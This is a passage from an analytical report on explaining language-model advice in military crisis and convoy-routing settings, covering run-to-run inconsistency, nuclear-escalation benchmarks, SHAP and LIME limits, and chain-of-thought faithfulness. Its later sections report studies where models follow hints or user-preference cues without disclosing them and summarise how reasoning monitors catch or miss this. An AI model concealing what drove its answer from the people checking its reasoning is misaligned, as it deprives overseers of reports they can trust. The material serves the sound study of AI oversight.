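Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, gave five models a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan and asked what the president should do. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt in each simulation and used software to score the difference in meaning between every pair, from 0 for identical texts to 1 for unrelated ones. In trials on ordinary questions and answers, replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference.

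All five models exceeded that level. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. The first advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now, while the second advised speeding up the delivery of automated defence systems and allowing crews to use non-lethal force. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduced the differences but did not eliminate them. When Shrivastava and colleagues removed random sampling and only reworded the prompt, most models varied about as much as they had at a temperature of 0.2. Some of this variation may be harmless, because two long answers can differ in many details and still lead to the same decision.

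*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) removes that doubt by making models choose from a list. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on expert-written scenarios and ran every prompt five times. In crises where the choices ranged from no escalation to using nuclear weapons, models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of prompts. DeepSeek was the least consistent at 25 per cent and Gemini the most at 72 per cent. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

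Models were more consistent on arms control (65 per cent) and on how to respond to another country's nuclear programme (63 per cent). Consistency reached 99 per cent on whether a country should build its own nuclear weapons, because the models almost always advised against it. A model's consistency can therefore vary with the kind of question, so a test on nuclear crises doesn't establish how it would choose between two roads.

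Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options in each of the five runs, so the runs were not identical. Order mattered little in the crisis scenarios, but Llama chose the second of two arms-control options 65 per cent of the time. The convoy model that preferred whichever route the query named first is an extreme example of such an order effect. Wording also had an effect. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate at which DeepSeek chose nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points. The rates for GPT and GLM each rose by about 4 points, and the other five models showed no significant change.

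Language can greatly change what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) put nine models in a strategy game and ran each version 30 times. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of English runs. Telling it to reason in English, the language it was already using, raised this to 93 per cent, while telling it to reason in Japanese gave 37 per cent. Five of the models launched in most runs whatever the language. Launching always guaranteed victory in this artificial game, so the percentages are weak evidence about real advice. The results do show that one line in the standing instructions can change a recommendation more than most reports would.

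Deadlines can change how a language model behaves. In the simulated crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 was patient in open-ended scenarios but took nuclear risks when a deadline approached.

### What a chart from one run can explain

For the convoy, the full prompt leads to "north" in nine runs out of ten. An officer who gets the tenth answer, "south", can't learn much from a chart that explains why the model usually recommends north. The reports were the same in all ten runs, so they can't explain why this answer differed, and the immediate cause was the random choice of a token.

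The problem is worse if a tester runs each combination only once and records 1 for north and 0 for south. Suppose every prompt with a landslide report happens to return north, as it would in more than a third of such tests. Of the two remaining prompts, the empty one returns north 40 per cent of the time, and the one with only the forecast returns north half the time.

| Empty prompt | Forecast only | Drone image | Driver's report | Forecast |
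|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | South | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| South | North | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| North | South | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| North | North | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four charts satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom, because each is the exact Shapley solution for its own set of answers. Yet the forecast appears irrelevant, as important as the landslide reports, or a reason to go south, depending essentially on chance. The scores based on long-run probabilities were 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, which match none of the four rows.

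Repeating the runs solves this part of the problem. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) ran each wargame simulation ten times for this reason, and Chen and Guo's 30 runs produced narrow intervals. But a narrow interval around an average score doesn't mean the next answer will be the same. The convoy chart should also show that the model recommends north in 90 per cent of runs, and whether rewording the query changes that figure. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) cautions that a model may express high confidence and still reverse its recommendation when someone repeats or rephrases the question. If the model does this, the officer needs to know before looking at any scores.

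### Documents the last prompt never contained

Each method so far explains one prompt and one answer. Naudot and colleagues explicitly limit llmSHAP to single calls. In an agent-based system, the recommendation comes at the end of a chain of calls, and the last prompt may contain little of the original evidence.

Suppose one agent writes a search request, another summarises the reports it finds, and a third reads the summary and recommends a route. If a tester scores the parts of the third agent's prompt, the summary gets nearly all of the attribution. That result is accurate, but it doesn't tell an officer whether the recommendation depends on a particular drone image. If the second agent left a driver's warning about a weak culvert out of the summary, the warning gets no score, because the third agent never saw it.

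To score the original reports, the tester has to remove different combinations of them before the summary and rerun the later steps each time. With a dozen model calls in the chain, each combination takes 24 seconds, so the 1,024 combinations of ten reports take almost seven hours. Removing a report may also change which steps the chain runs. Without the drone image, an agent might search for satellite pictures and find new evidence, so the test would no longer compare the same steps with and without the report.

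Retrieval causes a similar problem even in a simple pipeline. In the first convoy request, the software fetched three reports, and the engineer's note about the reopened bridge ranked too low to be included. If the tester deletes the driver's report from the prompt, the model sees only the other two. If the tester deletes it from the database, the software fetches the next-ranked document instead, which might be the engineer's note. The recommendation could then switch to the northern route, partly because the driver's report is missing and partly because the note has been added. Deleting the report from the prompt therefore measures how the model used it, while deleting it from the database measures how the whole system depended on it.

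Neither test is designed to find the note, and the second finds it only if it happens to be next in line. A tester could search for such documents by adding reports the software passed over and checking whether the recommendation changes. A database may hold thousands of these reports, so the tester would have to start with those that ranked just below the cut. The tester would therefore need a record of what the search returned and in what order.

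## How far attributions can be trusted

Nobody knows exactly how much a large language model relied on the driver's report, so testers have no correct answer to compare the attribution scores with. They have to check the scores' faithfulness indirectly, by changing the input and seeing whether the model's output changes in line with the scores.

### Deleting the highest scores first

A common test is to delete parts of the input one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and measure the output after each deletion. If the scores are faithful, the output should change quickly. Testers also delete parts at random for comparison, because deleting almost any text can change a model's output. The scores are useful only if deleting by score changes the output more than deleting at random.

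The second convoy request had two landslide reports and a forecast. The SHAP chart gave them 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, while the narrow LIME chart gave them 0, 0 and 0.10. The test gives these probabilities of recommending north:

| Reports deleted | In SHAP order | In narrow LIME order | At random, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Two | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

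After one deletion, the SHAP chart does worse than chance, because the other report still mentions the landslide. After two, it does much better than chance and the LIME chart does worse. A tester who stopped after one deletion would choose the LIME chart, which leaves out the landslide. Averaging over both steps is fairer and gives 0.70 for SHAP, 0.80 for LIME and 0.78 for chance.

The test also favours methods that calculate their scores by deleting things. That may partly explain why ContextCite beat TokenShapley on such a test.

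Deletion can also produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data, which is a harder problem. If a tester deletes single words, the driver's report might become "Landslide southern trucks not", and the probability of north could fall only because the text is garbled. Comparing the result with random deletion corrects for some of this, but deleting the most important words may damage a sentence more than deleting random ones. Developers can retrain a small model on damaged inputs so that the test inputs resemble its training data, but the test then describes the retrained model. Deleting whole reports causes less trouble because a prompt with two reports is much like any other prompt.

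### Planting a known cause

Testers can also add something that changes the model's output and check whether the method gives it a high score, as in the tests of LIME on huskies in the snow and of ContextCite on hidden instructions. For the convoy, a tester could add a line to the standing instructions telling the model to prefer the northern route, and include that line among the parts the method scores.

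The tester first has to confirm that the added line changed the recommendation, because if it had no effect, a low score would be correct. Planted causes also tend to be cruder than natural ones, so a method that finds a blunt instruction might still miss a slight preference for whichever route appears first in the query.

Developers can build models in ways that make post-hoc explanations misleading, so a buyer has reason to run such tests independently of the vendor.

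*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that an explanation can be faithful to the model and still contain no information. An example would be "The model recommended north because this prompt leads it to recommend north." An officer needs scores that help predict what the model would do if its input changed.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that SHAP scores cannot support such predictions in general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness, which is Shapley's efficiency under another name, requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. Linearity requires that, when a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's score depends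 only on that input's effect. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the actual input.

The theorem also assumes that the input varies over a range, as rainfall does, and that the baseline includes values some distance from today's. The model must come from a family flexible enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces joined together. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition.

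Suppose the forecast is for 40 millimetres of rain, and an officer wants to know whether slightly more rain would make the model more likely or less likely to recommend north. The officer has only the SHAP score to go on. The theorem states that for any rule the officer might use,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the chance of recognising the first behaviour ("more likely") when it is the true one, and sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second. Both are for the least favourable model in the family. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which reaches the limit, so no rule based on the score can guarantee better results than guessing.

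An example with a single input shows why. In this case, the SHAP score is the model's output for today's value minus its average output over the baseline. The baseline here is two past days, one with no rain and one with 80 millimetres. The table shows the probability that each of five models recommends north.

| Model | 0 mm | 30 mm | 40 mm (today) | 50 mm | 80 mm | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
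| A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | −0.20 |

Rain has a score of 0 in models A, B and C, yet a little more rain makes A more likely to recommend north, makes B less likely to, and has no effect on C. Models A, D and E behave identically between 30 and 50 millimetres, but rain's scores in them are 0, 0.20 and −0.20. The score depends partly on what the model does at 0 and 80 millimetres, which the officer did not ask about. More generally, the proof shows that for any behaviour near today's value and any score, some model in the family has both.

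People do read scores this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on survival.

The theorem is about the worst case, and training might produce models whose scores are more informative. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For each input, they asked whether raising or lowering it would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. They found the true answers by changing the input by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, perhaps because the networks had learned fairly simple patterns, but every method was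 close to guessing on images. The experiments show that the problem occurs in trained models, but none of the networks was a language model, so it is still unclear how common the problem is in military software.

SHAP still works for linear models, which respond to an input the same way everywhere, and a gradient correctly describes the effect of a very small change. More importantly, a tester can change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model responds to any of ten inputs. The check would never raise a false alarm and would detect a real response more than 90 per cent of the time, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. At two seconds a run, it would take about 11 hours. An officer with a narrower question, such as whether 50 millimetres of rain would change the advice, could edit the forecast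 and run the model 100 times in under four minutes.

The theorem does not directly cover reports that are either present or absent, as in the earlier convoy tables. With three reports, a tester can measure all eight combinations and doesn't need to infer anything from the scores. The theorem becomes relevant when someone asks how the recommendation would change if a report's content changed slightly.

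### High scores for irrelevant inputs

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have collected many cases in which SHAP gives a high score to an input that did not affect the output. The simplest is in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026). With its numbers rescaled, this example could describe a program that predicts the convoy's travel time in hours.

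| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Northern road (paved) | 4 | 4 |
| Southern road (unpaved) | 1 | 5 |

Today the convoy is taking the northern road in the rain, and the program predicts four hours. If all four situations are equally likely in the baseline, the average prediction is 3.5 hours. The average is 4 hours for the northern road and 4.5 hours for rain. The road adds half an hour when it is considered first and subtracts half an hour when it is considered second, so its SHAP score, the average of the two effects, is 0. The rain adds an hour when it is considered first and nothing when it is considered second, so its score is 0.5.

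The northern road takes four hours in any weather, and the prediction can only change if the convoy changes roads. From these scores, a planner would wrongly conclude that the rain had lengthened the journey and that the choice of road had made no difference.

Huang and Marques-Silva base their criticism on a strict definition of relevance. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the output, whatever the other inputs are. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would become insufficient if any input were removed. Here the road is sufficient by itself, so the rain is irrelevant.

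In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) tested all 65,534 non-constant functions with four yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. For 62 per cent of them, an irrelevant input scored higher than a relevant one, ignoring plus and minus signs, in at least one of the function's 16 cases. Across all the functions, this happened in about 105,000 of roughly a million cases, or 10 per cent. An irrelevant input had the highest score in fewer than 0.2 per cent of cases.

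One objection is that these functions are tiny and were not trained on anything. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) anticipates this and replies that the number of counterexamples is evidence enough. That establishes that the scores can mislead, but not how often they do so for models in use. Létoffé and colleagues have since constructed similar examples with continuous functions, so the problem is not confined to yes-or-no logic.

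Published defences of attribution methods mostly appeal to experience. Létoffé and colleagues quote SHAP users who cite its "demonstrated effectiveness", its contributions to discoveries in leading journals, and the more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues reply, fairly, that popularity cannot establish rigour. Christoph Molnar, who wrote a widely used textbook on explanation methods, defends them more generally in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* In Molnar's experience, different methods usually give a coherent picture of a model, though Molnar calls this evidence anecdotal.

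A better defence of SHAP is that the rain's score of 0.5 correctly describes how much the news of rain raises the expected travel time when the road may not yet be known. The score reflects journeys on the southern road, which this convoy is not using. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that explanations are summary statistics of complicated functions, and that researchers rarely discuss how those statistics relate to the questions people have. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) had already advised against using the scores except in narrow settings where their meaning is clear. This defence justifies the calculation, but it doesn't help a planner who reads the chart as a list of what mattered today.

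The critics would keep Shapley's rule. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) attribute the problem to the quantity that SHAP divides up, which is the average output. They would instead give a set of inputs a value of 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it is not. In the travel example, the road then correctly scores 1 and the rain 0.

When a model outputs probabilities, someone has to decide how close two outputs must be to count as the same. In the convoy table, this choice determines whether the forecast gets the lowest score or the highest. The full prompt leads to north with probability 0.90. If anything within 0.15 of that counts as the same recommendation, either landslide report is sufficient by itself, so each scores 0.5 and the forecast scores 0. If the limit is 0.05, a sufficient set needs the forecast and one landslide report. This has the same structure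 as the glove market, with the forecast as the only left glove, so the forecast scores 0.67 and each landslide report scores 0.17.

The corrected scores are also hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so no known method is always fast. For complex models, the critics' software checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, and its guarantee covers only that sample. Létoffé and colleagues compared the software's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was about 0 for handwritten digits but 0.84 for measurements of iris flowers, so their summary of "essentially no correlation" fits the digits but not the iris data.

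### Scores for a language model's internal features

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied the internals of the language model GPT-2 Small. They used a program called a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the numbers in one of the model's layers as a list of 32,768 features, most of them zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as praise.

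The texts were single sentences from film reviews. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two simple classifiers to tell from the features whether a review was positive or negative. The linear classifier was right 76 per cent of the time and the other, a small neural network, 74 per cent. The researchers used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the classifiers' answers, averaging over 2,000 sentences. They then increased the strength of 116 of the features in GPT-2 itself, one at a time, and measured how this changed the gap between its scores for "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

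The SHAP scores were weakly related to the size of the effects. The rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relationship, was 0.26 for the linear classifier and 0.28 for the network. Both correlations remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The scores' signs did not predict the direction of the effects; the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, which could easily be due to chance. For the network, SHAP and two gradient methods agreed with one another much better (0.42 to 0.80) than any of them agreed with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

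The failure to predict direction is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems. For a linear classifier, a feature's averaged SHAP score is its weight multiplied by its average value in the test sentences minus its average value in the baseline sentences. Both sets of sentences came from the same collection of reviews, so the size and sign of that difference are probably mostly due to chance. The classifier's weights alone predicted direction reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.41.

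SHAP was somewhat better at predicting the direction of a feature's effect when Xie and Al-Moubayed scored 100 sentences individually and switched features off. Among the features active in a sentence, that sentence's own scores correlated weakly with direction (0.14 and 0.09), while the averaged scores correlated negatively (−0.31 and −0.44). The averaged scores were at least as good at predicting the size of the effect, so a chart for one recommendation and a chart averaged over many suit different purposes.

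They also tested SHAP on known causes, using 100 pairs of sentences that differed by one edit. When they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful", SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that had not about 79 per cent of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the figure was 52 per cent, barely better than chance. GPT-2's output still moved in the expected direction in 77 per cent of the deletions, so the missing word usually affected the model even though SHAP could not reliably identify which features had changed. They suspect that a deletion changes many features slightly.

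Xie and Al-Moubayed caution that they tested one small model, one layer and one task, and too few features to rule out modest relationships. When they repeated the main test with ten random draws of 20 features, none of the 150 results remained significant after correction. They set the strength of their interventions using a different measure from the one they reported. The SHAP scores explained the classifiers, but the effects were measured in GPT-2. A feature can help a classifier recognise praise without GPT-2 using it to choose the next word. The study therefore doesn't show that scores for whole reports in a prompt would fail in the same way, but it gives vendors who offer charts of internal features good reason to test the size and direction of effects separately.

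### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a separate explanation can't match a complex model completely, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead of the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and users can't know which. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends models that people can read directly. Atakishiyev and colleagues give linear regression and small decision trees as examples of such models.

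Rudin argues, against the usual objection, that readable models are often as accurate as black boxes on structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age or number of previous arrests. In the best-known example, three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will offend again. Rudin suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder rule would require vendors to report how well readable models perform on the same task.

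Route choice fits this argument quite well. An officer can read and dispute a rule such as "go north if the southern road is blocked or more than 30 millimetres of rain is expected, unless the northern bridge is closed". Anyone can understand the rule without a SHAP chart and work out which route it would recommend if the forecast changed.

But the reports arrive as free text, which a rule cannot process. A language model could fill in a form with entries such as "southern road blocked: yes, drone image, 06:10", and the rule could then use those entries to choose the route. The language model might still fill in the form incorrectly, for example by misinterpreting a report that a crew had cleared the landslide. The officer could catch this by comparing one entry with one sentence, which is much easier than finding out why a model recommended the northern route.

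A form only has room for what its designers expected. If the driver warns about a weak culvert and the form has no line for culverts, the rule can't take the warning into account. Other tasks, such as summarising diplomatic cables or drafting a plan, require text that no short list of rules could produce. Even sorting texts into two groups can be hard for readable models. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's study, a classifier that used only words with positive or negative meanings was right 63 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for the linear classifier that used GPT-2's internal features. A better readable model might narrow that gap, but Rudin's evidence is about structured data and doesn't show that the gap would close.

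Rudin's rule would therefore still allow language models for work that nothing simpler can do. For the convoy, the Pentagon could ask the vendor to test a form and a short list of rules on past route decisions. It could then let the language model choose the route only if the model did clearly better than the form and rules.

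## The model's own written reasoning

An officer who wants to know why the model recommended the northern route can ask it and get an answer in plain English within seconds, without anyone having to choose a baseline or a neighbourhood first. Many researchers also treat such text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used models' written reasoning and estimated that 244 of them also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so.

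### Before the answer and after it

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later.

The model writes its justification after its answer. In the first convoy request, it wrote, "Take the southern route, because the northern bridge is damaged." It had already written "southern" before it gave the reason, so the reason could not affect the recommendation. The same applies when the officer asks "Why?" afterwards. The model then reads the reports and its own recommendation and writes a likely continuation, usually a sensible argument for that route. If someone had replaced the recommendation with its opposite, the model could probably have defended that too, by citing the rain.

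A chain of thought can influence the model's answer, but it may leave out other things that do. The model performs a large calculation for every token, and the token records very little of it. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) demonstrates this with filler tokens, which add length but no information about the problem. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8 to 57.0 per cent on one task and from 71.8 to 81.8 per cent on another. The filler gave the model more room to compute without showing a reader what it computed.

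A model's written reasoning can also stay much the same when its answer changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared pairs of responses in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. Excluding the final statement of what the answer rested on, the reasoning in these pairs was 96 per cent as similar as in pairs with the same answer. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed along with its answer.

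### Slipping a hint into the question

Researchers usually test written reasoning by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts that favoured a particular answer, for example through a pattern in the position of the correct answers. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning did not mention the pattern, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*.

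Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the length of a chain of thought is not evidence that it includes what influenced the answer.

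Young ran a larger version on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to that answer, and then had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Five of the hints were added text, and they changed 10,276 answers.

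| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags around the question listed this answer as the key | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

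The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, as an officer might name one route first. It changed only 186 answers, too few to include in the comparison.

Rates for individual models ran from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of active parameters explained little of the difference. The overall rate was 69.7 per cent when Claude was the judge, but 82.6 per cent under a second procedure that used keywords and a panel of three other models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that blunter hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and updates to the model may explain the gap. A vendor who quotes a model's faithfulness rate therefore also needs to specify the hints and the judge.

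Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords. About 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought referred to the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt asked for exactly one option, which invites a short answer. Either way, an officer whose screen shows only the final answer would miss most of the admissions. Several companies also show customers only a summary of the reasoning, which can leave out the hint.

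Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. Any short text must leave out most of a model's computation, and omitting the hint does not make the remaining sentences false. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. The objection is fair if the question is whether the written steps influenced the answer. But an officer who reads about rain and landslides is still misled about what to check if the real influence was the order of the routes.

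*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured which steps in a chain of thought affected the answer. When a model gave the answer that a hint suggested, far fewer steps affected it than without the hint. In the five examples out of 100 where the model resisted the hint, the number hardly changed.

### Hints that arrive with the documents

Most hint experiments put the hint in the user's message. In a military pipeline, it would more often arrive in a retrieved document. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the location matters. They gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and asked for an opinion on a related question. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a software tool. They counted how often a model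 that followed the preference wrote that it was tailoring its answer.

All 15 models disclosed this less often when the information came from a tool. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap in disclosure ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. These results suggest that if the convoy software retrieves staff emails showing that the commander dislikes the northern road, the model might recommend the south and write only about bridges and weather.

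As a possible remedy, Gema and colleagues instructed models to name the source of everything they used. The gap between the two channels narrowed for seven models but widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models disclosed hints in the user's message less often. A contract clause requiring such an instruction would therefore achieve little without a test of the particular model.

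### When the task needs written reasoning

The early experiments used hints that were easy to follow. A model can read "the answer is B" and choose B without writing anything down. The research group METR argued that written reasoning should be more informative when the model cannot do the work without it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested this with mathematics questions that the models had failed in all ten attempts. The researchers added clues that took some work to decipher, including one that gave the answer as the length of a line of Latin plus 4,002.

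In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly hid what it was doing. This count uses a relaxed standard, under which reasoning passes if it mentions the clue or shows every major step of deciphering it. Models still failed fairly often under the stricter standard of the earlier studies, which requires a mention of the clue. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them.

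METR then asked OpenAI's o3 model to read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and decide whether the writer had used one. It caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2 per cent of those that did not. Even with this accuracy, false alarms can outnumber correct warnings when the problem is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 convoy recommendations depended on a hidden clue and the same rates applied. The detector would catch 99 of them and wrongly flag 376 others, so about four out of five warnings would be false.

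*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) found a similar pattern in 11 newer models. With simple hints, every model followed the hint more often than chance, frequently without mentioning it. This concealed use was 3 percentage points above chance for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 points above for GPT-5.5. When the hints required a calculation, concealed use fell to around chance for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the harder hints but almost always disclosed them. The experiment doesn't show whether other models failed to work out the hint or became less willing to use it once they had to reason about it openly.

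Which tasks need written reasoning depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues found that most models needed it to multiply long numbers, but Opus 4.8 hardly did. Ward, Gould and Woodruff report in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of tasks models can complete without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year. A favourable test result for one model might therefore not hold for its replacement.

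Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found a more basic gap in the argument. They asked small models to diagnose thyroid conditions from patient records. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning, so the reasoning could not have been a justification for an answer the model already had. They then removed one fact, such as the patient's sex, and sampled at least 1,000 new answers. The minimum share of correct answers that the fact must have influenced is

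$$R=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of the correct answer with the fact and $p_0$ the probability without it. For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct diagnoses, and a note about a thyroxine query at least 24 per cent. The model almost never wrote that either had played a part.

This is consistent with METR's result. METR's models had to decipher the clue in writing. Bürger's models also needed to write to reach a diagnosis, but the patient's sex could influence that reasoning without appearing as a step in it. When the researchers added the patient's sex only after the model had settled on an answer, this detail had just 7 per cent of its usual effect, so most of the effect came through how the reasoning developed. The largest model they tested had 31 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

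The same formula applies to the second convoy request. The model recommends north with probability 0.90 given all three reports and 0.50 given only the forecast, so the landslide reports influenced at least 44 per cent of its recommendations to go north. If fewer than 44 per cent of those answers cited the landslide as a reason, the written reasoning would omit a major influence.

A model could also choose between two roads without writing anything, and written reasoning is least reliable on tasks like that. Scheduling 40 trucks with different loads and fuel limits would probably be a better test, because the model would have to write down intermediate results that a tester could check.

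A tester can also edit the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a chain of thought and measures the effect. In the convoy example, the tester could change "the southern road is blocked" to "the southern road is clear" and let the model continue from there. If the model still recommends north just as often, that sentence probably did not determine the recommendation.

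### Turning scores into prose

Some systems use a language model to describe SHAP or LIME scores instead of its own reasoning, since few officers want to read a table of coefficients. In *NEURON* (2026), a system for clinicians, written accounts scored 0.79 out of 1 for ease of understanding, against 0.27 for the raw SHAP output. They also covered inputs that accounted for 94 per cent of the total SHAP score. But a written account could mention every important input and still add a reason not found in the scores, which a coverage measure would not detect.

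*Bridging AI and Ethics*, by Simonae, Marcon and Casanova, describes in enough detail to check one such system that explains credit decisions to applicants in Brazil. A model made of decision trees approves or rejects the application, SHAP and LIME estimate how much each of the applicant's details influenced the decision, and a language model from OpenAI turns those estimates into a short text with advice.

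The design includes three safeguards. The prompt forbids the language model from inferring values that are not in its input. The software is supposed to pass on only details that affect the credit model's performance, and to highlight a detail only if SHAP and LIME agree on whether it helped or hurt.

Simonae and colleagues evaluated the scores by hiding the five most important details, which reduced the credit model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 1.0 to 0. The prose had no effect on this result. To evaluate the prose, they ran ten invented applicants through the system and judged its explanations clear and practical. They acknowledge as a limitation that no applicants or loan officers rated the texts.

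The published texts contain several mistakes. The second applicant has held their current job for 24 months. SHAP gave "time at last job" a score of −3.32, and the language model attributed this to "extended unemployment". It then advised the applicant to reduce the time since their last job. Nothing in the score indicated unemployment. The language model seems to have misread the label and given a common reason for rejecting someone.

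The first applicant's text says the salary is a positive factor according to SHAP and a negative one according to LIME, although the third safeguard should have kept it out. The sixth applicant's text says that 30 months in a job is "slightly below the ideal range of 22 to 75 months", even though 30 falls within that range.

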